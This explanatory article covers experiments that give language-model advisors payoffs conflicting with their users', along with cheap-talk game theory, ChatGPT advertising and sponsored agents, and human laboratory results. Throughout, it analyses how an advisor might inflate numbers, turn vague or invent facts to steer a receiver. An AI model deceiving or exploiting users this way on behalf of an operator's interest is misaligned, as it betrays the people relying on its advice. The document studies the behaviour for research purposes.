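# Experiments that give language-model advisors payoffs in conflict with their users'

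## What a conflicted-advisor experiment is

In a conflicted-advisor experiment, a language model advises a person who lacks information that the model has. The experimenter gives the model a goal that differs from the person's, has it write a message, and compares the message with the truth. Repeating this with increasingly large conflicts of interest shows whether the advice stays accurate, becomes vaguer, shifts towards what suits the model, or becomes false.

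Suppose an advisor knows that a product is worth 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The buyer does not know this and must choose a value to act on, for instance when deciding how much to order. Acting on 0.40 would be best for the buyer, but the advisor earns most if the buyer acts as if the product were worth 0.52. The advisor writes one message, and then the buyer decides.

The honest message is "0.40", but the advisor could also coarsen it, which means saying something true but less precise, such as "it is worth more than 0.25". A buyer who believes this message, and who thought every value equally likely beforehand, will act on the middle of the remaining range, 0.625. That is above the advisor's target of 0.52, but slightly closer to it than 0.40 is.

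The advisor could also inflate the number and write "0.52". A credulous buyer would act on 0.52. A buyer who has seen many of this advisor's messages, and has learned that they run 0.12 too high, would subtract 0.12 and act on 0.40. Much of the difficulty in judging these experiments arises because a false message can be fully informative, as it is for the second buyer, while a true message can leave out most of the information.

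Finally, the advisor could invent a fact, such as "an independent laboratory ranked this first in its class" when no laboratory tested it. The word "deception" fits this case best, although "0.52" also deceives a credulous buyer and the line between the two cases is not sharp. The buyer cannot correct for an invented fact by subtraction, because such a claim has no fixed distance from the truth. An experiment can record these inventions only if it lets the advisor write sentences rather than just a number.

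### The terms

Economists call the advisor the sender and the buyer the receiver. The state is the fact that the sender knows and the receiver does not, here 0.40. The bias, written *b*, is how far the action the sender wants lies above the action that is best for the receiver, here 0.12. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use exactly this arrangement to test language models, and 0.12 is the largest of their five bias levels. If *ω* is the state and *a* the receiver's action, they set the payoffs as

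receiver: −(*a* − *ω*)²  sender: −(*a* − *ω* − *b*)²

Each side loses the square of the distance between the receiver's action and the action that side prefers. In the opening case, if the buyer acts on 0.40, the buyer loses nothing and the advisor loses 0.0144. If the buyer acts on 0.52, the buyer loses 0.0144 and the advisor loses nothing.

Because the losses are squared, the two parties still have a good deal in common, and without that overlap a sensible buyer would have no reason to listen to the advisor. If a product is worth 0.80 and an uninformed buyer guesses 0.50, the buyer loses 0.09, and the advisor, who wanted a guess of 0.92, loses about 0.18. Both would rather the buyer knew roughly how good the product is, and they disagree only about whether the guess should be 0.80 or 0.92.

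### Cheap talk and committed messages

Messages of this kind are called cheap talk. Sending them does not lower the sender's payoff, they bind nobody, and the receiver cannot check them. According to Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, the sender finds lying no burden and is not punished for it, but also cannot make a binding promise to tell the truth. The receiver knows this and interprets the message accordingly.

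Cheap talk can still carry information, depending on how closely the two parties' interests align. Crawford explains that when their interests are directly opposed, the only stable outcome is babbling, in which messages carry no information about the state and the receiver ignores them. When their interests are close, the sender can use what Crawford calls "intentional vagueness", revealing only which interval the state lies in. The intervals become fewer as the bias grows. Standard theory therefore predicts coarsening, which looks like the mildest of the advisor's options.

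Crawford also points out that the theory leaves out the literal meaning of messages. In the formal model, a message means whatever the receiver can infer from the fact that the sender sent it, so "blue" would work as well as "0.52" if both sides used it for the same products. But people share a language with each other and with language models, and "0.52" can be called inflated or false only because it already has a literal meaning. An experiment in plain English therefore measures both what a message literally claims and what a well-informed reader could learn from it, which the theory does not distinguish.

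The assumption that the sender cannot make binding promises does a lot of work. To see how much, leave the opening case for a moment and take a seller who gains from every sale, whatever the product is worth, facing a buyer who will purchase only if the expected value is at least 0.6. All values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Suppose the seller can bind itself, before learning the value, to recommend exactly those products worth more than 0.2. A recommendation then signals an average value of 0.6, the buyer follows it, and the seller sells four products out of five. (A scrupulous seller who recommended only products worth 0.6 or more would sell two out of five.)

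If the rule doesn't bind the seller, a seller who discovers that the product is worth 0.1 gains by recommending it anyway, so every product gets a recommendation. The average value of a recommended product falls to 0.5, and the buyer stops buying. Economists call the version with the binding rule Bayesian persuasion. In that version, the sender misleads nobody about the rule and profits from choosing it well. In cheap talk, the sender picks the message after seeing the state, and any rule announced beforehand isn't binding.

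Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat a language model's advice as cheap talk, arguing that the model writes after it has seen the relevant facts and cannot commit to a message policy that an outsider could verify. This seems right for a single conversation. It is less obvious for the company behind the model, which sets the model's instructions in advance for a very large number of conversations and so has something like a rule. But a rule works as a commitment only if receivers can tell whether the company keeps to it, which is hard for a user who sees only the replies.

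### The model as sender

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its developer first trains it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, which sets the billions of numbers inside it, called weights. After this stage, the model is a poor assistant and may answer a question with a list of further questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests with good replies, so that it does what a request asks. Safety training, which overlaps with instruction tuning in practice, adjusts the weights so that the model refuses dangerous requests and, in many developers' versions, avoids misleading the user.

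A reasoning model has had additional training in writing out its working before it replies, which helps with problems that take several steps. Hasani Balyani and colleagues compare four "instruction-tuned" models with four "reasoning" models, but the reasoning models have had instruction tuning as well.

The operator is the company that deploys the model in a product. It may be the developer itself, or a shop or bank that rents the model. The operator writes the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages and that the user usually does not see. In a real product, the system prompt can introduce a conflict of interest, such as an instruction to favour the house brand, and experimenters can put their artificial conflict in the same place.

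How a model will respond to such a line is hard to predict. Instruction tuning gives some reason to expect it to pursue the goal in its instructions, and safety training gives some reason to expect it to tell the user the truth regardless. A reasoning model can also try to work out which message would earn the higher payoff.

### Where the experiments come from

The game in the opening case goes back to a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. Economists later ran cheap-talk games in the laboratory, and Crawford's survey describes the usual procedure. The experimenter repeatedly pairs subjects anonymously and at random, so that nobody has a reputation to protect with a particular partner. The rules are announced publicly, and subjects get used to the game through practice rounds or repeated play. They communicate by computer or by written notes passed through the experimenter,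 because meeting face to face would introduce motives that are not part of the theory. Subjects are paid according to how they do in the game, which makes the conflict of interest real.

When Crawford wrote, most of this work concerned messages about what players intended to do next, rather than messages about private facts, which are the kind an advisor sends.

In the 2020s researchers began using language models as experimental subjects. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite work from 2023 onwards that treats models as simulated economic agents or as players of strategic games. They also cite other research that tests whether models answer truthfully, without giving them any stake in the answer. A conflicted-advisor experiment combines the two by checking what the model says against a known truth and giving it a payoff that rewards departing from that truth.

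An experimenter can put the same situation to a model thousands of times, which is harder to do with people. Hasani Balyani and colleagues made 12,000 separate calls in the part of their study that they fixed before collecting data. But nobody pays the model, and the advisor "earns more" only in the sense that the experimenter has written so in its instructions. A goal given this way is a prompted payoff. Evidence about prompted payoffs may not carry over to trained payoffs, which are goals that somebody has trained the model to pursue by adjusting its weights, or the other way around.

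### Advertising in ChatGPT

Interest in these games has probably spread beyond academia because chatbots can have commercial reasons to favour one answer over another. Hasani Balyani and colleagues have in mind recommender systems that aim for engagement, sales assistants that aim for purchases and negotiating agents that aim for concessions. ChatGPT has also carried advertising since February 2026.

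OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test that began on February 9 with logged-in adults in the United States on the two cheapest tiers, Free and Go. OpenAI chooses ads by matching those advertisers have submitted with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads. Someone researching recipes, for example, may see an ad for meal kits. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages. At launch, OpenAI kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It also states a principle of "answer independence", under which ads do not influence answers and are labeled and visually separate from them.

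ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users and annualized advertising revenue of $1 billion, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), an October preprint on how such platforms should price their plans, takes its revenue figure from OpenAI. Around the start of December, OpenAI put the figure at $3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

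By October 21, ChatGPT ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. A single unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026) described investor presentations with a target of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030.

Only some users in those countries see ads so far. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) gives outside estimates that 43.4% of eligible users in the United States see them. It also puts financial services at 2% of American ad spending on ChatGPT in April and 13% in September. This increase matters because bad financial advice can cost users much more than bad advice about small purchases such as meal kits.

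OpenAI says that ads in ChatGPT appear beside its answers and don't influence them, which would mean ChatGPT is not a conflicted advisor. Ji and colleagues take this claim as given and consider what would happen on a platwhere sponsorship did influence the answers. For example, if a user asked for a comparison of software products, the reply could favor the sponsor's product through its selection, order, or framing of products, even if every sentence were true. They add that suspicion alone can do harm, since a user who worries about commercial influence may rely less on a reply that is in fact independent.

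A newer ad format is much closer to the opening case. OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 16, 2026). A user who clicks an ad can chat with an agent sponsored by the business. According to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*, the brand chooses the material the agent answers from, such as a product feed or a help centre. By November, businesses in the United States could also publish an unpaid version, which Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* describes as a separately labelled chat that speaks for the brand. OpenAI builds the agent from the business's instructions. The business learns the themes of the conversations but does not get the transcripts.

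Here the agent is the sender, the shopper is the receiver, and the state is how well the product suits that shopper. The bias comes from the brand's interest in a sale. This setting does not fit cheap talk exactly, because the label reveals the motive and the shopper can check some of what the agent writes. A shopper can confirm a price on the brand's own site, but it is much harder to find out whether a rival's product would have suited them better.

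## Working out what each theory predicts

Standard cheap-talk theory predicts that the advisor in the opening case will be vague. Rival theories, in which lying itself lowers the advisor's utility or people think only a few steps ahead, predict an exact number that is too high. The message "0.52" therefore contradicts the standard theory and fits both rivals. The payoffs in the opening case are enough to derive each prediction.

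### Why exact numbers don't hold up

A buyer who has learned to subtract 0.12 from the advisor's claims correctly reads "0.52" as 0.40. But an advisor who expects this subtraction writes "0.64" instead, so the buyer should now subtract 0.24. The claims keep rising until they reach the top of the scale, and at every step before that, at least one party has a reason to change what they are doing.

Economists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither party could do better by changing only its own. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that every equilibrium of this kind of game is a partition equilibrium, in which the sender reveals only the interval that contains the true value.

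Intervals can remain credible when exact numbers can't because they rule out small exaggerations. An advisor who reports exact numbers can always overstate slightly to raise the buyer's estimate. If the only messages are "low" and "high", the advisor must choose between the truth and a large exaggeration, which may raise the estimate further than the advisor wants.

The intervals can't be arbitrary, though. Suppose "low" covers values below 0.5 and "high" covers the rest, so the buyer acts on 0.25 or 0.75. An advisor whose product is worth 0.45 wants the buyer to act on 0.57, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it writes "high". Every advisor with a product worth more than 0.38 does the same. Once the buyer notices, "low" comes to mean 0 to 0.38, the buyer acts on 0.19 or 0.69, and the cut-off falls again, to 0.32. It keeps falling, to 0.29 and then 0.275, and settles at 0.26.

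### The partition equilibrium

To find directly where the cut-offs *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, …, *t*_N = 1 settle, Hasani Balyani and colleagues start from a sender whose state lies exactly on one of them. All states are equally likely, so if a receiver knows only that the state lies between *t*_{j−1} and *t*_j, its best action is the midpoint, *a*_j. The sender at *t*_j must be indifferent between the messages for the intervals below and above. If it preferred the upper one, so would senders slightly below it, and the cut-off would move, as it did in the example.

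This sender wants the action *t*_j + *b*. Its loss depends only on distance, so indifference means that its target is halfway between the two actions on offer:

*t*_j + *b* = (*a*_j + *a*_{j+1}) / 2

Writing each action as the midpoint of its interval turns this into

*t*_j + *b* = (*t*_{j−1} + 2*t*_j + *t*_{j+1}) / 4

and rearranging gives

*t*_{j+1} − *t*_j = (*t*_j − *t*_{j−1}) + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest has length *ℓ*₁ and there are *N* of them, their lengths add up to *Nℓ*₁ + 2*bN*(*N* − 1). That sum must equal 1, so

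*ℓ*₁ = (1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1)) / *N*

The lowest interval needs a positive length, which requires 2*bN*(*N* − 1) to be less than 1. The largest whole number that meets this condition is

*N* = ⌈ −1/2 + 1/2 · √(1 + 2/*b*) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Two intervals are possible only if 4*b* is less than 1. At *b* = 1/4, the upper interval would have to be longer than the lower one by the whole length of the scale, so the lower one would have zero length. When *b* is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling.

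Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, as Cai and Wang (2003) note in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. If the buyer ignores all messages, the advisor gains nothing by choosing one over another and may as well write the same thing every time. If the advisor does that, the buyer is right to ignore the messages. This holds even at *b* = 0, where honest advice would suit both of them.

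There is also an equilibrium for every number of intervals between 1 and *N*, so the theory gives a maximum for how much the sender reveals but doesn't predict a single outcome. Hasani Balyani and colleagues use this maximum as their benchmark. A sender that uses fewer than *N* intervals may be playing a less informative equilibrium or just communicating badly, but one that uses more than *N* reveals more than any equilibrium of the game allows.

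### The opening case in full

At *b* = 0.12 the formula gives *N* = 2. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the intervals are [0, 0.26] and [0.26, 1], and the buyer acts on the midpoint of one of them, 0.13 or 0.63. An advisor with a product worth exactly 0.26 wants the buyer to act on 0.38. Both midpoints are 0.25 away from 0.38, so the advisor is indifferent between them, as equilibrium requires.

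When the product is worth 0.40, the advisor says "above 0.26" and the buyer acts on 0.63. That is 0.11 above the advisor's target of 0.52, so the advisor loses 0.0121. The buyer, who wanted 0.40, loses 0.0529. If the advisor sent the other message, the buyer would act on 0.13 and the advisor would lose about 0.152.

The receiver's average loss over all products is the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12, which here is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 = 0.0352. Under babbling, it would be 0.0833. The sender's average loss is always the receiver's plus *b*², here 0.0496, because the receiver's errors average out to zero within each interval and leave the sender short of its target by *b* on average.

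Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculate the same quantities for each bias in their study. The last row follows from the same formulas.

| Bias *b* | Largest *N* | Cut-offs between intervals | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
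| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0833 + *b*² |

The interval counts are a little misleading. At *b* = 0.04 and *b* = 0.08, the lowest interval covers only about one hundredth of the scale, so only two or three products in a sample of 200 would fall into it. Nearly all the messages from a sender who played the four-interval equilibrium perfectly would look like those of a sender with three intervals. The losses rise more smoothly than the counts fall, and they are probably a better measure of how much vagueness the theory predicts.

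The prediction also depends on the scale being continuous. Cai and Wang's laboratory game has only five states: 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. A sender in state 5 with a bias of 0.5 wants the action 5.5. Telling the truth gets it 5, and the smallest upward lie gets it 7, which is worse. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium in their game for any bias up to 1, and babbling is the only equilibrium once the bias exceeds 2.5. A bias of 1 is one eighth of the distance between the lowest and highest states. Cai and Wang note that on the continuous scale, a bias of one eighth already limits the sender to two messages, below 1/4 and above it. Honest advice on a five-point scale may therefore be consistent with the standard theory.

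### If lying has a cost

Cheap-talk models assume that lying does not in itself lower the sender's payoff. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) drops this assumption. A sender may have to pay to fabricate evidence, face legal penalties, or dislike lying. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be a trained reluctance to state falsehoods, if the model has one.

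In their worked example the sender loses an additional *k*(*m* − *ω*)², where *m* is the number it reports and *k* sets how much lies cost. Each extension of a lie therefore costs more than the last. Suppose that the sender inflates every report by an amount *v* and that the receiver has learned to subtract *v*. If the sender now adds a further small amount *ε*, the receiver's action rises by *ε*. That action was *b* short of the sender's target, so the sender gains about 2*bε*. The lie was already *v* long, so the extra cost is about 2*kvε*. The two balance when

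*v* = *b* / *k*

and at that point the sender has no reason to exaggerate any further. (In the exact solution the inflation starts from zero at the bottom of the scale and then approaches *b*/*k*.) The messages are false, yet the receiver can work out the state from every one of them. It is a strange outcome for the sender, who pays for lies that fool nobody. It can't stop, though, because a receiver who expects inflation would read an honest number as a low one.

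This result needs a scale with no upper limit, such as the future price of a stock. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sender can't claim more than 1. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, proves that full revelation is impossible on a bounded scale, however costly lying is. In the equilibria he studies, senders with low states make inflated claims that still reveal the state, while senders with high states all make the highest claim.

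With *k* = 1 and *b* = 0.12, Kartik's equations imply that an advisor's message reveals the product's value if that value is at most about 0.83, and that every advisor with a higher value claims to have a 1. The advisor whose product is worth 0.40 writes roughly "0.52". If the bias rises to 0.25, where cheap talk conveys no information, messages still reveal values up to about 0.66. Messages convey some information as long as the bias is below *k* + 1/4. They approach the truth as *k* grows, while nearly all advisors end up in a group making extremely inflated claims as *k* shrinks towards zero.

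Kartik also lets the sender be vague without penalty, by claiming only that the state lies in some range. In one equilibrium, the receiver treats any such claim as if the state were at the bottom of the range, so the sender never gains by being vague. He shows this for senders whose bias is so large that they always want the state to seem as high as possible, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a bias of 0.12. Still, it is close to the opposite of the cheap-talk prediction, and it suggests that whether a conflicted advisor becomes vague depends a good deal on how suspiciously people read vague answers.

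In all these models, the size of a lie is its distance from the truth along the scale. They cannot represent the invented laboratory ranking from the opening case.

### If some buyers are credulous

Credulous receivers can have much the same effect as lying costs. Kartik and colleagues consider a sender, such as a financial analyst publishing a forecast, who addresses a large audience and cares about its average response. A fraction *α* of the audience believes whatever it reads, and the rest correct for the sender's usual distortion. The sender then reports the state plus *b*/*α*.

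If half the buyers are credulous, the advisor reports 0.64 for the product worth 0.40. The credulous half act on 0.64, while the others subtract 0.24 and act on 0.40, so the average is 0.52, the advisor's target. With fewer credulous buyers, the advisor must inflate its report more to move the average by the same amount. If only one buyer in ten is credulous, the inflation reaches 1.2, which is more than the whole scale, so this model also needs a scale with no upper limit.

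A sender also inflates its claims to a single receiver if it thinks the receiver might be credulous, even if the receiver isn't. Experiments on language models need to allow for this, since a model trained on a lot of text about gullible customers may inflate its claims to a receiver who isn't gullible.

Credulity also changes who gains from removing the conflict. In the cheap-talk model the bias only destroys information, which hurts the sender as much as the receiver. Kartik and colleagues point out that a bank would then want to separate its research from its investment business voluntarily. If some investors are credulous, the bank profits from misleading them and may keep the conflict. They see this as a possible reason for regulators to require the separation, which would protect credulous investors and make no difference to the others. The same reasoning would apply to a company that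 earns money from the products its chatbot recommends.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Equilibrium play is hard for people new to a game, because they must find the right strategy and also trust that the other side has found its counterpart. Crawford's course slides, *Minicourse on "Level-k Thinking"*, point out that even players capable of such reasoning may doubt that others are. Level-k models instead assume that each player expects the other to be one step less sophisticated and responds accordingly.

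*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) used this approach to explain lies about intentions between enemies, starting from the Allies' feint at Calais before the Normandy landings. In some of its main cases, fully rational players exploit less rational ones without being fooled themselves. Cai and Wang adapt the approach to lies about private facts, partly because their human senders revealed more than equilibrium allows. In most games, the lowest-level player chooses at random. Here a random sender would already be playing the babbling equilibrium, so Cai and Wang follow Crawford and make the lowest-level sender truthful and the lowest-level receiver trusting.

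At the next step the sender expects trust and names the action it wants, which is the state plus the bias. The receiver one step up expects that and subtracts the bias. After that the pattern repeats:

| Steps up the ladder | Sender writes | For a product worth 0.40, *b* = 0.12 | Receiver of the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the state | 0.40 | believes the number |
| 1 | the state + *b* | 0.52 | subtracts 0.12 |
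| 2 | the state + 2*b* | 0.64 | subtracts 0.24 |
| 3 | the state + 3*b* | 0.76 | subtracts 0.36 |

If the sender is *s* steps up and the receiver is *r* steps up, the receiver acts on the state plus (*s* − *r*)*b*, as long as the claims stay within the scale. The receiver loses nothing when both are on the same step, and the sender loses nothing when it is exactly one step ahead. A sender two steps ahead overshoots its own target. For a product worth 0.40, the claim reaches 1.00, the top of the scale, at the fifth step, so further steps cannot raise it.

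Level-k and lying costs can predict the same message. An advisor who thinks one step ahead sends "0.52", and an advisor with a lying cost of *k* = 1 sends nearly the same message. Testing one bias level won't separate the theories, and testing several may not either, since both predict that inflation grows in proportion to the bias *b*. The ratio of inflation to bias is more useful. Level-k senders should inflate by whole multiples of *b*, whereas senders with lying costs can inflate by any multiple, so a sender who consistently adds half its bias fits lying costs much better.

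Another test uses the receiver's reputation. If a sender with a lying cost knows that its receiver is credulous, it does best to inflate by *b*/(1 + *k*), which is 0.06 at *k* = 1. A sender on the ladder with no lying cost would still add the full *b*, 0.12.

### The best message depends on the receiver

The sender's results therefore depend heavily on the receiver. The next table compares three ways of advising at *b* = 0.12, averaged over all products. The calibrated receiver has learned what the sender's messages indicate in practice.

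| Sender's strategy | Sender's loss, credulous receiver | Sender's loss, calibrated receiver | Receiver's loss, credulous | Receiver's loss, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the state | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0 | 0 |
| Report the state plus the bias | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0 |
| Report the equilibrium interval | 0.0496 | 0.0496 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 |

(The zero for the sender in the second row ignores products worth more than 0.88, for which the report would exceed 1. If the receiver can't act on more than 1, the figure is about 0.0006.)

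Inflating the report by the bias seems safe for the sender. The sender loses no more than it would by telling the truth if the receiver is calibrated, and gets everything it wants if the receiver is credulous. With either receiver, the sender loses more than three times as much by playing the equilibrium strategy as by being honest.

An equilibrium strategy can do this badly because a calibrated receiver adapts to whatever the sender does, whereas the buyer's responses in the partition equilibrium are fixed. The buyer acts on either 0.13 or 0.63 and has no separate response to "exactly 0.40", so the advisor can't do better by becoming precise on its own. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' study, the receiver is a statistical rule that they fit to the sender's messages after collecting them, so the rule treats precise messages as precise.

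Such a receiver is right on average whatever strategy the sender uses, so the sender cannot shift the average action towards its target. The sender's average loss is a fixed *b*² plus the receiver's average squared error, which vagueness only increases. Hasani Balyani and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their own benchmark. The partition is a good reply to a receiver who is also playing the equilibrium, but a poor one if the receiver has already adjusted to the sender.

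Fitting the receiver after the sender's whole pattern of messages is in place gives the sender something like the binding rule that cheap talk rules out. A sender who thinks about one message at a time has a different incentive. If the receiver is sure to subtract 0.12, the advisor with the product worth 0.40 does best to write "0.64", because the buyer then acts on 0.52. Since the sender gains by exaggerating further, "state plus bias" is not an equilibrium either. But if the advisor makes a habit of this, the receiver learns to subtract 0.24, so "state plus bias" is hard to improve on for a sender whose readers will eventually catch up.

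A language model in one of these experiments has to guess how the receiver interprets messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' instructions, for example, tell the model only that a receiver will read its message and choose an action. If the model sends "0.52", the number alone doesn't show whether it is exploiting a receiver it takes to be credulous, relying on one it expects to correct for the inflation, or following a habit without any strategy.

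The theories' predictions about a growing bias are easier to tell apart:

| Theory | The sender's message as *b* grows | What a calibrated receiver can still learn | What happens to a credulous receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, most informative equilibrium | Fewer and wider intervals, from seven at *b* = 0.01 to two at 0.12; babbling from 0.25 | Less and less, then nothing | While intervals remain, acts on the middle of the stated one, with larger errors that average zero |
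| Lying costs, scale from 0 to 1 | Exact numbers, too high by about *b*/*k*, with more senders crowding at the top | The exact state below a cut-off that falls as *b* grows | Acts on a number that is too high by about *b*/*k* |
| Partly credulous audience, scale with no top | Exact numbers, too high by *b*/*α* | The exact state | Acts on a number that is too high by *b*/*α* |
| Level-k reasoning | Exact numbers, too high by *b* for each step up the ladder | The exact state, until claims reach the top of the scale | Acts on a number that is too high by *b* for each step |

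## How human advisors behave in the same games

Human senders give receivers more information than cheap-talk theory allows, mostly through precise, exaggerated claims rather than vague ones. Anyone testing a language model therefore needs to compare it with people as well as with the theory. A model that still informs its receiver when its bias is so large that the only equilibrium is babbling has departed from the theory in the same direction as people do.

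*Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) reports two findings that have held up across about 25 years of experiments. Senders reveal less when their interests are further from the receiver's, as cheap-talk theory predicts. They also inflate the true number instead of only indicating a range that contains it, and receivers can infer more from these messages than they could in equilibrium. *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) describes such overcommunication as "a persistent theme" of games with one sender and one receiver.

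### Five numbers and four biases

Cai and Wang ran their five-state game on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Subjects switched at random between sender and receiver, and never met the same partner twice. The sender could send one of the five numbers or have the computer draw one from a set, such as "5 or 7 or 9", but the receiver saw only the number drawn.

The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 subjects and used biases of 0.5, 1.2, 2 and 4. In the most informative equilibrium, senders are fully honest at 0.5, reveal only which of two groups the state belongs to at 1.2 and 2, and babble at 4. Cai and Wang measured information by correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together perfectly and 0 when neither tends to rise or fall with the other. Each cell below gives the equilibrium value, then the observed value.

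| Bias | Plays of the game | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 70 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 390 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 580 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

The messages became less informative as the bias grew, but at biases of 1.2, 2 and 4 they remained much more informative than in equilibrium. This extra information did not lead to better decisions at 1.2 and 2, where receivers' actions followed the state slightly less closely than in equilibrium. That second result did not hold in another session, where penalties for error were milder and senders could send "7 or 9" unchanged. There, actions followed the state more closely than in equilibrium at all three of the larger biases.

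Even at a bias of 0.5, the correlation between state and message was 0.92 rather than 1. Some senders made mistakes or experimented. Some of a model's error may likewise be unrelated to the conflict, so its messages at a high bias are best compared with its own messages at a low bias.

At a bias of 4, more than half of all messages were "9":

| Message | Times sent | Average state | Receivers' average action |
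|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

The receivers discounted high numbers, but not enough. Of the "5" messages, 44% came from senders in state 1 and 29% from senders in state 5. Senders who sent "5" in state 1 overstated the state by 4, which was exactly their bias.

Cai and Wang also calculated what fixed strategies would have earned against the actual players in a 31-round session at this bias. A receiver who believed every message would have averaged 58.2 points, one who ignored all messages 71.6, and one who had learned what each message tended to mean in practice 76.6. The real receivers averaged 65.7, so they would have done better to ignore the messages, even though the messages were useful to someone who could interpret them correctly. A sender who always told the truth would have earned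 22.8 points, compared with 48.7 for one who always wrote "9".

Practice didn't move people towards equilibrium. The correlation between state and message was 0.24 in the first five rounds of that session and 0.34 in the last six. Cai and Wang contrast this with an earlier experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, in which senders became more guarded and receivers less gullible. Those subjects played 60 rounds, met each partner about ten times, and saw a record of how other pairs had played. This kind of feedback may be necessary for learning, and a model that plays every round in a separate call doesn't receive it.

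To test the suspicion that receivers simply defer to experts, Cai and Wang gave senders a signal that matched the state only about nine times in ten, and told everyone so. Overcommunication continued at about the same level.

### When people can write sentences

A sender who can only pick a number cannot easily say "somewhere above 0.26". This format might push people to exaggerate with precise numbers and so produce the overcommunication that experimenters report. Language models write prose, so it matters whether the human results also hold when people write prose.

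Minozzi and Woon recruited 74 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, and gave 36 of them a slider for choosing a number and the other 38 an open text box. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100. The bias was 80 for fifteen rounds and then 40 for fifteen more, equivalent to 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 80, the only equilibrium is babbling. At 40, the sender can at most reveal in equilibrium whether the state is above or below −80.

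The text box increased overcommunication, contrary to the experimenters' expectation. The correlation between state and action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. Receivers' actions missed the state by an average of 39.0 with text and 43.6 with numbers. In both groups, actions came closer to the state when the bias fell.

Research assistants sorted the 570 typed messages by how much the sender claimed to reveal. About 72% gave a precise number, 13% were imprecise ("a medium positive number"), 11% contained nothing relevant ("Rainy days are not fun") and 4% named an interval. The partition equilibrium calls for interval messages, which senders were free to write but rarely did. Blume, Lai and Lim had suggested that people avoid announcing intervals because it sounds stilted in ordinary language, and that a sender whose state is the highest possible would more naturally just say so.

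The numbers people typed were also more accurate than those chosen with the slider. At the larger bias, slider numbers rose by an average of only 16 for every 100 the state rose, while typed numbers rose by 63. At the smaller bias, slider numbers rose by 63 and typed numbers by 87. Senders in the text group could avoid giving a number, so the typed numbers come only from messages in which they chose to be precise.

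Text also let senders state the facts and ask for a favour in the same message. In almost a quarter of messages, senders mentioned both the receiver's best action and their own. About 16% of messages appealed to fairness and 11% to honesty. One sender told the receiver that the target was 75 and added, "can you put 90 cause I'm honest, pleaseeee". A program that scores the last number in this message would record an inflated report, although the sender stated the truth and then openly asked for a higher number. Experiments that let models write prose need a rule for scoring such messages.

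At the larger bias, senders, who were better informed than receivers, earned about $1.16 more per round with text than with numbers. Receivers gained $0.14, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The experiment had only three sessions of each kind, and the larger bias always came first, so part of the improvement at the smaller bias could be due to practice. People also had only one fact to write about. They could phrase their claim about it as they liked, but they had little occasion to invent supporting evidence, such as the laboratory ranking in the opening case, so the results are better evidence about exaggeration in prose than about fabrication.

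### Why people reveal so much

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Senders may think only a step or two ahead, dislike lying, care about the receiver's losses, or make mistakes.

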